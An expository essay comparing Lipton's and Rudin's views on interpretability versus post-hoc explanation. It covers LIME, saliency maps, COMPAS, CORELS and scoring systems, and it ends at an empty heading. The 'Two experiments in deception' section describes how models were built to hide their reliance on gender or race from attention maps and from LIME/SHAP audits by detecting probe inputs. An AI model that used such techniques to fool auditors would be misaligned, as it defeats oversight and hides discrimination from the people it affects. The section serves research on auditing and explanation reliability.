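# Lipton's "Mythos of Model Interpretability" and Rudin's Case Against Explaining Black-Box Models

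## What Lipton and Rudin each argued

In machine learning, interpretability is roughly the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its predictions. A model here is a formula that a computer fits to past examples. It takes in facts about a case, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and returns a prediction, such as the risk of death. Some models fit on an index card, but others, especially deep neural networks, pass their inputs through many layers of arithmetic, and nobody can follow the whole calculation. Researchers have worked on making models understandable since at least the early 1990s, without agreeing on what that requires.

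Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers use "interpretability" to mean several different things and seldom say which. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand directly instead of trying to explain models they can't.

Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, presented "Mythos" in 2016 at a workshop on human interpretability, part of the machine-learning conference ICML. He revised it in 2017, and in 2018 *ACM Queue* (in its May–June issue) and *Communications of the ACM* published a magazine version. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, presented a short, blunter paper, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), at a workshop at the NeurIPS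 conference. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published her expanded version, Rudin (2019), in May of that year.

### Why accuracy may not be enough

Lipton borrows an example from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced readable if-then rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients.

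Asthmatics with pneumonia in the data really did die less often. Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher who worked on the study, explained in a talk that doctors considered these patients to be in great danger, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. A hospital that relied on such a model to decide whom to admit could have turned away asthmatics whose lives admission would have saved. The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same extra care.

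The team judged the neural network too risky and instead used logistic regression, a much simpler formula that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Caruana reasoned that if the rule-learning method had picked up the asthma pattern, the network probably had too. He worried more about what else the network might have learned that the rules did not show. A later conference abstract on the same work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gives that worry some support. When the researchers fitted a newer kind of readable model to the problem, they found the same false reassurance for patients with chest pain and heart disease, neither of which appeared in the 1990s rules. A readable model therefore shows its own mistakes but is at best an indirect guide to the mistakes of a different model trained on the same data.

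Lipton draws a narrower lesson from the case. If a hospital used the model for triage, asthmatics would get less aggressive treatment, and the model's predictions about them would stop being true. (The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* has the word "presumably" in front of the treatment story, which is fair, since the data alone cannot establish why the asthmatics survived.)

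### Lipton's argument: one word for several things

The standard scores for a model need only its predictions and the true answers. Lipton reasons that if a hospital or a court also asks for an interpretation, it must want something those scores leave out. Demand for interpretability therefore arises where the training objective differs from the real-world aim. Often nobody can write that aim as a formula. A hiring system, for example, should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but no obvious function measures ethics or legality.

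Lipton finds five aims in the literature that people have for models beyond accuracy. The first is trust, which could mean several things. If it means confidence that a model predicts well, a good record of accuracy is enough and interpretability has no further use. Trust might instead mean only that people feel more comfortable with what they understand. It might also depend on which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing on average by handing control to a model that fails only where humans also fail, but if it fails on cases that humans find easy, there may always be a reason to keep a human watching.

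Some researchers hope to learn about causes. A simple model may show a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, but an unobserved factor can also produce an association, so the model can only suggest a hypothesis to test. Others care about transfer, meaning whether a model still works when conditions change. Examples include pneumonia triage and credit scores, which borrowers can improve by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending. Another aim is to give people useful information. A diagnostic program might help a doctor by showing similar past cases, even if it doesn't show how it works.

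The last aim is fairness. Courts already use predictions of re-arrest in deciding whom to release, and the accuracy of those predictions is little assurance that they don't discriminate by race. European rules were also raising the prospect of a right to an explanation. Lipton argues that such an explanation is useful only if it makes claims that someone could show to be false, and if there is a way to change the decision when someone does. These aims can call for different explanations, since a display of similar cases might satisfy the doctor but be worthless to a defendant who wants to contest a score.

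The methods on offer are as mixed as the aims. Lipton divides them into two families, transparency and post-hoc explanation, and allows that the border between them is not absolute. Transparency concerns how the model works, and it comes in three forms:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and work through the whole model to its prediction in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
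- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's predictions that someone produces after training, using a method separate from the model's own computation. It may be a sentence, a heat map over a photograph, or a list of similar cases. People explain their own decisions in much the same way. Nobody can trace the workings of a colleague's brain, and the colleague may not explain a decision by the same process that produced it. Humans fail all three forms of transparency, so people who call human decision-makers interpretable must mean that humans can give post-hoc explanations.

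Lipton does not choose between transparency and post-hoc explanation. Post-hoc methods let users keep an opaque model and its predictive performance, but the explanations may be plausible and false. Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense. Researchers can show directly that a model is transparent, but for a post-hoc method they must state an objective and give evidence that the method meets it. By this standard, the popular claim that linear models (which add up weighted inputs) are interpretable and deep networks are not is true only in some senses. Lipton also warns against giving up predictive power too readily. For example, insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could hinder improvements in health care.

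"The Mythos of Model Interpretability" contains no experiment. Lipton bases his argument on a reading of other researchers' work, which is the right kind of evidence for a claim about how they use the word "interpretability" but cannot establish which methods work.

### Rudin's argument: use a model people can follow

Rudin argues that people should start with a model they can understand, instead of training a black box and then a second model to explain it. She limits this recommendation to decisions that deeply affect people's lives and to searching for faults in a model.

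Rudin calls a model a black box if its formula is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as with most deep networks, or secret because a company owns it. Some models are both. Researchers at least know which inputs a complicated but public model uses and can study its parts, but they may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple but secret one. Rudin points out that a company that wants to keep its formula secret has a reason to make it long, because rivals could easily reconstruct a very short one.

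Rudin objects to explaining a black box with a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate its predictions. This report calls the simpler model a surrogate. Fidelity measures how often the surrogate gives the same prediction as the black box. Faithfulness is a stricter standard that requires an explanation to describe what the black box actually computes. A surrogate can match nearly every prediction without being faithful, because it may rely on quite different inputs.

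The alternative is an interpretable model, also called a model that is interpretable by design. Rudin declines to give one definition for all purposes, but she writes that such a model usually obeys constraints on its form that make it useful to someone or that respect what experts know about the domain. For example, a constraint might require that predicted risk never fall as a certain input rises. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a first principle, stating that the constraints exist so that humans can more easily understand the model, its predictions or the data, and that they can differ dramatically between domains.

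In tabular data, each column means something on its own, such as age or number of past arrests, unlike a single pixel of a photograph or a single word of a text. For such data, the constraint is usually sparsity, meaning few inputs or few rules. Rudin cites psychological research showing that people can hold about seven things in mind, give or take two. Sparsity makes no sense for pixels, so for image recognition she looks to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples.

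Rudin calls it a myth that choosing an interpretable model over a black box necessarily means giving up accuracy. Her reasoning rests partly on the Rashomon set, which is all the models that predict a given dataset about as well as the best one. If that set is large, it probably contains a model people can understand.

Rudin also suggested how this advice could become law. Regulators could forbid using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She conceded that the first rule, applied too broadly, could drive companies away from work that benefits society.

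NIST, the US standards agency, overstated Rudin's position in a draft on explainable AI. It attributed to her the claim that deep neural networks are inherently black boxes and that people should avoid them in high-stakes decisions. Rudin replied in comments to the agency in 2020 that her papers do not make this claim and that they recommend interpretable deep networks for computer vision. She proposed wording that would have people reject a black box unless somebody can prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists, which is far harder than searching for one and failing to find it.

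### COMPAS, the recurring example

Much of the dispute concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score that predicts whether a person will be arrested again after release. Courts and parole boards across the United States have used it in bail and parole decisions. The score uses 130 or more factors, which staff enter from a survey, and the company that owns the formula keeps it secret.

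COMPAS is an odd example to use in a debate about machine learning, because experts designed it by hand and no standard learning algorithm produced it. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks it would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it, so it is a black box because it is secret, not because it is complex. Elsewhere in the same paper, she uses it to illustrate the dangers of "overly complicated" models. These two statements are compatible, since a person might understand the formula but still find it hard to fill in all 130 entries on the form correctly.

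Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes decided the outcome of bail hearings. If staff mistype 1% of entries, independently, the chance that a survey of 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin's more cautious estimate is over one survey in two. Two people with identical histories can therefore receive different scores, and neither can check the calculation.

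COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to weigh that separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If the formula were not secret, they could see that the factor was missing.

### Where the two vocabularies differ

Lipton and Rudin both distinguish understanding a model from explaining it afterwards, but they define "interpretability" differently. Lipton uses the word for both, so a deep network with a good post-hoc explanation has one kind of interpretability. Rudin thinks the word should apply only to understanding the model itself. She calls explaining it afterwards "explainability" and sees a "chasm" between the two. In her comments to NIST, she objected even to the phrase "self-explainable models" and asked the agency to restore "interpretable models" as the correct historical term.

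So a neural network can be interpretable in Lipton's sense but not in Rudin's, even if they agree about the network itself. Their other terms also correspond only loosely. Rudin's interpretability resembles Lipton's transparency, but she would include a model with a single light constraint on her spectrum, even though nobody could work through it by hand. Her definition also doesn't cover the training procedure, which Lipton puts in its own category.

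Rudin wrote that she had yet to find a single recent review that recognised the chasm between explaining black boxes and using interpretable models. Lipton's paper, two years older, had made this distinction its main division and called the two approaches competing notions. Whether that refutes her depends on how strong a distinction she meant by "chasm", since Lipton treats both approaches as legitimate and she does not. She also charged that the review literature takes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for granted. That charge fits "Mythos" better, because Lipton's remarks about keeping or giving up predictive power assume that transparency can reduce it.

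The field has not settled the matter since. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of brain-imaging research, reports that neither "interpretability" nor "explainability" has a formal definition in AI. Many researchers use the two interchangeably, it says, while others insist they differ. Lipton has, if anything, grown more sceptical. *“Interpretable” Machine Learning*, a later set of lecture slides by Lipton and Chai, calls the category a "waste-basket taxon", the biologist's term for a group of whatever fits nowhere else.

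Rudin's paper is not a reply to Lipton's, though it would be natural to read it as one. She does not cite "Mythos" among the 67 references of her full online version or the 52 of the journal article, although the longer list includes another paper from the 2016 workshop where Lipton spoke. Rudin and colleagues later complained about taxonomies that miss vast topics and definitions they disagree with, but did not say whose they meant. Rudin does not mention Lipton in her comments to NIST, and Lipton does not mention her in his slides.

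The only link between the two papers is Lipton's citation of a 2014 paper that Rudin wrote with Been Kim and Julie Shah, about a case-based reasoning model that uses typical examples. Lipton mentions it in a single sentence at the end of a passage on post-hoc explanation by example, whereas Rudin counts case-based reasoning among the things an interpretable model can do by design.

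## Explanations added after training: how they work and how they mislead

Some post-hoc methods, such as the widely used LIME, only feed the model inputs and record its outputs. Others, such as the classic saliency map, need access to the network's internals to calculate how the output responds to small changes in the input.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one prediction at a time and works on any model. Suppose a classifier has decided that an online message is about atheism and not Christianity. LIME then takes these steps:

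1. It splits the input into pieces a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of pieces removed.
3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the predictions.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
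5. It fits a linear model to the recorded predictions and lets only a few pieces, perhaps ten, have any influence. Those pieces and their weights are the explanation.

In symbols, let f be the black box, x the input and g a candidate surrogate from a family G of simple models. LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The term L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. In the linear version Ω simply forbids more than a set number of pieces, and

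L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is the same copy written as a list, with a one for each piece present and a zero for each piece absent. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Someone using LIME has to choose the pieces, the distance, σ and the limit on complexity, and Lipton and Chai warn in their slides that the output depends heavily on such choices. SHAP, a related method, scores each input by its average effect on the prediction across all combinations of the other inputs. It needs a baseline to represent an absent input, and Lipton and Chai call the choice of baseline arbitrary.

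LIME can still reveal real faults. The atheism classifier was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Saliency maps: which pixels the score is sensitive to

An image classifier gives each possible class a score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, asked how the score for class c, written S_c, would respond to tiny changes in a particular image I₀. Close to that image they replaced the network with a linear approximation:

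S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I evaluated at I₀

The vector w holds one number for each pixel (three for a colour pixel, of which the map keeps the one with the largest absolute value). A large number, positive or negative, means that a slight change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The saliency map plots these absolute values as brightness, and calculating it takes only a single backward pass through the network.

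The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a bright pixel in a saliency map as one the network is "looking at". This description is loose, because the network uses every pixel and the map only measures how sensitive the output is to each one. The book adds that raw maps tend to be noisy, then covers Grad-CAM, a later method that draws a coarser map from one of the network's internal layers.

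A saliency map is good enough for some jobs. Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but Simonyan's network was trained only on image labels, without marked object locations.

### Lipton's warnings

Lipton warns that a saliency map describes the network only at one exact image. Moving a single pixel may produce a very different map, whereas the weights of a linear model are the same for every input. Lipton and Chai later generalised the point, arguing that all there is to say about a model at exactly x is its output, f(x). Any further information must concern other inputs, so someone must decide which ones and how to summarise them.

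Lipton also warns that developers who adjust explanations until people are satisfied may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible but false ones. He compares this to college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

This can easily happen with written explanations. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose moves in a game and a second model learned to produce the kind of reasons human players had given. The second model's explanations could sound sensible regardless of how the first model chose its moves. Language models now generate reasons for their own answers without a second model, but those reasons may still not be the real ones. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, notes that such text can contain fabrications and change dramatically with the prompt, and that other researchers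 caution against treating it as an explanation.

A 2018 experiment, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrates the plausibility problem. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), it found that explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. Lipton and Chai discuss the same experiment and conclude that, without further information, nothing can be learned about the model from most current saliency maps.

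### Rudin's argument from fidelity

Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to the black box would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original, so any explanation worth having must be wrong somewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded most of this when they introduced LIME, writing that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

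The argument works only against explanations that try to replicate the model, which is how Rudin defines "explanation". A statement about part of a model, such as "This score does not change when the person's address changes", can be entirely correct without making the model redundant.

Rudin then argues that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and if users can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any single one. If anything, this understates the problem, because matching the black box's prediction is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. At 90% fidelity, at least a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and possibly all of them.

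Rudin's main example is a dispute over COMPAS, the secret re-arrest score. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as an input. Race still made a difference after the model accounted for age and criminal history, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

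A linear model could go wrong here if, for example, the score falls steeply through people's twenties and then levels off. A straight line fits that pattern badly, and if the racial groups in the data differ in age, a race term can absorb some of the misfit. Race would then appear to matter in the surrogate even if the original formula didn't use it.

This shows that ProPublica's model could not establish what COMPAS computes. It doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race, and Rudin claims only that it is "entirely possible" that COMPAS does so. It also doesn't settle whether the score is fair, since a formula based on criminal history can weigh more heavily on one racial group without using race as an input.

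An invented example shows the gap between fidelity and faithfulness. In a town of 100 people, a model labels anyone with three or more prior arrests as high risk. That includes 37 of the 40 people who live in Eastside and two of the 60 who live elsewhere. A surrogate that labels everyone in Eastside as high risk, and nobody else, agrees with the model on 37 people in Eastside and 58 elsewhere, or 95 in total.

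Suppose one of the 37 moves across town. The arrest record is unchanged, so the model still returns high risk, but the surrogate switches to low. Someone who had believed the surrogate might have moved house to get a better score, or used an appeal to argue about an address when the real problem was a wrongly recorded arrest. Li proves a general result of this type for explanations meant to capture the patterns in a dataset. If a simplified explanation is systematically wrong about some group of cases, a shift in the population towards that group will reveal the error, however accurate the explanation was on average before.

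LIME would probably get this example right. It would change the neighbourhood but not the arrests, the prediction would stay the same, and LIME would give neighbourhood almost no weight. The surrogate failed because it learned from real records, in which arrests and neighbourhood are correlated. ProPublica's analysis had the same weakness, since it relied on the scores of real defendants. So Rudin's objection is strongest where outsiders can't query the model, as with COMPAS. Where they can, LIME avoids the problem by querying the model about made-up people, though this has its own drawback.

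### Incomplete explanations and extra work

An explanation can also be accurate but give too little detail. Rudin shows saliency maps of one photograph of a dog for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class. The maps show which parts of the picture the network is sensitive to, but not how it uses them. Rudin also objects that researchers usually publish the map only for the correct class, which hides the problem.

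Explanations also add work. If a black box seems to be malfunctioning, its users have two models to debug, the black box and the one that explains it, and a strange explanation could come from an error in either.

Rudin includes typing errors in COMPAS surveys under the same heading, but they are an argument against long forms. A form with three entries instead of 130 would cut the chance of a mistake from about 73% to 3%. A published formula with 130 inputs would be just as prone to these errors. A post-hoc explanation can't correct them, because it explains the score that came from the mistyped form.

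### Two experiments in deception

In 2019 two groups set out to build models whose explanations would mislead. The first targeted attention, a component of many language networks that gives each word a weight and passes on the weighted sum. People often read these weights as a guide to which words mattered. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, a group that included Lipton, trained networks to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender would be a useful clue. Then they added a penalty to the training objective:

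R = −λ log(1 − a)

where a is the share of attention on gender words such as "she" and "Mr", and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one network, the share of attention on gender words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A network that never saw these words reached only 93.3%, so the manipulated network must still have been using them. It could do so because it mixes information between neighbouring words before applying attention. In a related test, the researchers forced the attention on gender words to zero after training, and the network still identified the person's gender more than 99% of the time.

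Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students 50 highlighted biographies for each version of the network. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the original network's predictions and none of the manipulated network's. They rated the manipulated network's highlights almost as believable as the original's (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). Three people is a tiny sample, but the accuracy results don't depend on them. Attention weights are part of the network's own calculation, so an explanation can be unfaithful even when it doesn't come from a separate model.

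The second group, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), exploited LIME's reliance on artificial records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, they used ProPublica's data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They wrote a deliberately racist classifier that labelled every African American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. They then trained a detector to distinguish real records from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP generate. The finished system applied the racist rule to records that looked real, and a harmless rule based on a made-up feature unrelated to race to records that looked altered.

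For LIME the deception was complete. The made-up feature came out as the most important for every defendant in the test set, while the system gave the racist classifier's answer on every real record. SHAP was harder to fool. The attack pushed race out of first place for 84% of defendants when the harmless rule used one made-up feature and 67% when it used two, and the system matched the racist classifier on 91% of real records. (The introduction to the paper says the explanations did not flag race as important for any test case, which is stronger than these SHAP figures allow.)

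This also weakens one defence against Rudin's 90% argument. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested measuring how well each local surrogate fits and reporting the result, so that users would know which explanations to doubt. But LIME measures the fit on the altered copies, where the rigged system behaves well.

Neither experiment shows how often explanations mislead when nobody is trying to deceive. The experiments matter most for audits, where a company controls both the model and its training and wants approval.

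### When a local explanation tells you anything

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be, a question that also applies to honest explanations.

They begin with a set F of all the functions the model might be, given what is already known about it. Learning the prediction at x₀ rules out every function that gives a different answer there. Learning the explanation as well rules out some more. They call the explanation informative if the functions left after the second step form a less complex set than those left after the first. They measure complexity using Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the best function in a set can match random labels.

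If we know that a model is linear, its value and gradient at one point x₀ determine it completely, so a gradient explanation is as informative as possible. If the function can also have tiny, steep wiggles around the straight line, the gradient at x₀ might reflect only a wiggle and be uninformative about the model elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable, and that SHAP is uninformative if we know only that the model is a decision tree. This formalizes Lipton's remark about moving a pixel.

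Explanations become informative again under stronger assumptions. Gradients work if the function is known to have small slopes and little curvature, and SHAP works for shallow trees. Alternatively, the developer can guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around x₀.

Günther and colleagues conclude that without such guarantees current local explanations are "meaningless", and they doubt that these methods could satisfy the EU's AI Act. This goes somewhat too far, because the theorems concern what an outsider can deduce from one explanation and very weak background knowledge. A trained network may be much smoother than the least smooth function in its class, though someone has to show that it is. The result weakens the case for using SHAP on trees, because a tree shallow enough for SHAP to be informative may be one that people can read. Post-hoc explanation is better suited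 to a smooth neural network, which can satisfy the condition and still be impossible to follow.

### Explanations as idealised models

Philosophers have challenged the inference that an explanation is useless if it is wrong somewhere. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong by pointing out that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. Physicists, for example, learn from calculations that assume frictionless surfaces. On this view, a surrogate simplifies a black box in the way an idealised theory simplifies nature. Will Fleisher, another philosopher who defends the comparison, calls the surrogate a model of a model.

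Rudin would probably answer that physicists have a good idea of when friction matters, whereas a defendant doesn't know whether a surrogate has failed in his case. Physicists also can't replace nature with something simpler, but a court can replace its risk model. She doesn't object to the approximations if people call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

The defenders' better argument is that explanations sometimes help. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which radiologists using an AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency masks than without them. With the masks, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that doctors already rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. Lipton makes a similar point about human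 explanations.

The same authors also report plenty of evidence against explanations. In some studies, explanations made people more inclined to defer to the machine, or made the human and the AI perform worse together than they did without explanations. In another, empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on the task, so a good result with lung X-rays is a poor reason to use saliency maps in a bail hearing.

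This fits Lipton's demand for evidence that a post-hoc method meets a stated objective. Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, tried to supply some. They trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. There was no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The fault was also easy to see once LIME had highlighted it, and Hatherley and colleagues cite later work in which explanations could fail to reveal false clues.

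Rudin would still reject LIME here if the stakes were high, and she recommends interpretable models for troubleshooting too. The evidence favours Lipton's more permissive rule for troubleshooting. A developer who gets a misleading explanation can test the suspicion it raises by photographing a husky in snow, and loses an afternoon if the suspicion is wrong.

Scientists are in a similar position, provided they test what they find. Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that explanations of AI models can contribute to genuine scientific understanding if researchers make them testable. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model describes only the model. In the pneumonia case, a faithful explanation would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted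 risk. That was true of the model but would be dangerous to believe about asthma itself. Oh and Jin allow that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but scientists then have to check them against evidence from outside the model.

A defendant or a loan applicant usually can't run such tests. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that a person who challenges a LIME explanation is challenging an approximation that a different system built. The outcome of that challenge wouldn't show whether the model was right. If an explanation has to be contestable, as Lipton wanted, Rudin's objection holds unless someone can show that the explanation describes the model's actual reasons in that case.

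## Building interpretable models, and whether they cost accuracy

With an interpretable model, a defendant can see the actual reasons for a score, so nobody has to show that a separate explanation is faithful to the model. This helps only if researchers can build such a model and it predicts accurately enough to use.

### Minimising error and size together

Rudin treats the search for a readable model as an optimisation problem. From a family of candidates, such as all lists of if-then rules, a computer looks for the model that minimises

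(fraction of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

Size can mean the number of rules in a list or the number of end points in a decision tree. The constant λ is the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Suppose a three-rule list misclassifies 34% of cases and a ten-rule list misclassifies 32%. At λ = 0.01 they score 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42, so the shorter list has the lower, and therefore better, score. The longer list would have the better score if λ were below about 0.0029. Choosing λ therefore means judging how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model. Rudin and colleagues accept that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy, especially in very small models, but they deny that interpretability in general does, because sparsity is only one of the constraints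 that can make a model easier to follow.

Other constraints fit the same scheme. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) built a neural network that learns a separate effect for each factor, such as a driver's age, and for selected pairs of factors. They designed it to use few factors, to keep the effects smooth, and to make some effects only rise or only fall as the factor increases.

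These problems are hard to solve exactly, so older methods take shortcuts. CART, a tree-building algorithm from 1984, chooses one split at a time and never goes back to fix a bad one. Rudin and colleagues show a small test problem on which CART grew a tree with 16 end points and 69.4% test accuracy. GOSDT, a newer algorithm that optimises the whole tree, reached 73.2% with nine end points. A poor result from CART is therefore weak evidence that small trees predict badly.

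### How CORELS finds the best rule list

A rule list is read from the top, and the first rule that fits the case decides the prediction. CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, finds a provably optimal rule list for yes-or-no predictions. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, described it in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017).

For re-arrest, the researchers gave CORELS about 122 possible conditions, which allow some 5 × 10²⁰ different lists of ten rules, too many to try. CORELS instead builds lists from the top down. A case that fits an early rule never reaches the later ones, so later rules cannot undo earlier mistakes. Every list with the same beginning therefore has a score of at least the mistakes so far plus λ for each rule so far.

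Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list found so far scores 0.37. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 36% of all cases, no list that begins with them can score below 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38. CORELS can discard them all without looking at any. Several other facts shrink the search further:

- A rule that decides fewer than a fraction λ of the cases cannot repay its own cost.
- If two beginnings contain the same rules in a different order, CORELS needs to keep only the better one.
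- If two people have identical records but different outcomes, every list must get at least one of them wrong.

When no candidates remain, the best list found is provably optimal. Proving this usually takes much longer than finding the list. On New York police data with 46 possible conditions, CORELS found the best list in about a hundredth of a second at λ = 0.01, then took 70 seconds to prove that no list was better. At λ = 0.0025, the whole run took about 27 minutes.

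"Provably best" here means best on the training data, among lists made from the conditions the researchers supplied. A different kind of model could still predict better.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main exhibit is a list that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is 18–20 and male, predict arrest.
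- Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues used the records of 6,907 people whom the county had scored with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. They split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Close variants of the list above were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. Results varied by about two percentage points between rounds, so the two were effectively equal in accuracy. Eight other algorithms, including random forests (which combine many decision trees), also showed no significant difference.

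All these methods were mediocre. About 46% of the people reoffended by the study's definition, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. The test also favoured CORELS a little, because CORELS was trained on records from the same county and because reducing COMPAS's ten-point scale to yes or no discards information. The eight other algorithms had only the same few inputs as CORELS, so their results can't show how a complex model would perform with richer data. COMPAS did have richer data, but its 130 or more factors gave it no visible advantage. These results are strong evidence against paying for a secret score in Broward County, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general.

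The list did not remove the racial disparity either. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black people than for white people. Angelino and colleagues point out that Black people in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white people. They say people can debate the list's fairness more easily when they can see its rules, but they do not claim that the list is fair.

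### Points and curves

Scoring systems are an alternative to rule lists. They give each fact a whole number of points, and the total determines the risk. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months adding and removing variables and rounding numbers to make one. RiskSLIM, an algorithm she developed with Berk Ustun, searches for the best whole-number points between −10 and 10, with a penalty of λ for each fact the score uses. It produced a five-item score for re-arrest in which each item adds or subtracts one point.

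A generalized additive model is more flexible because it adds up a separate curve for each input, so the predicted risk of re-arrest can fall through a person's twenties and then level off. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a popular version that can also include the joint effects of pairs of inputs. People can inspect each curve, but the complete model may be very large.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

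Rudin's theoretical case rests on the Rashomon set, the group of near-best models for a dataset. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Outcomes are noisy. Of two people with identical records, police may arrest one again and not the other.
2. Noise makes a model's measured error less reliable, and models do worse on new cases than on their training data.
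3. Modellers respond by choosing from a simpler class of models. Within that class, a larger share of the models seem about equally good.
4. Simple functions can often approximate complex ones. If the set of good models is large, some of these simpler neighbours probably belong to it.
5. An accurate model that people can understand therefore probably exists.

The argument assumes that there is enough noise and that simple models can approximate the complex ones well. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. For example, an outcome might depend on whether ten random yes-or-no answers include an odd number of yeses, with chance reversing the outcome 10% of the time. Many different neural networks could come close to 90% accuracy, but a list of short rules would do no better than a coin toss, because the outcome can't be predicted from any nine answers without the tenth.

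Even when the assumptions hold, they imply only that a simple model is likely to exist. In 2019 Rudin wrote "if this theory holds" and warned that such models may be hard to find. The Rashomon set also includes any model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's. A simple model that is half a percentage point less accurate than the best may therefore count as a success for the theory, even if that difference matters to a hospital.

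### How far the claim extends

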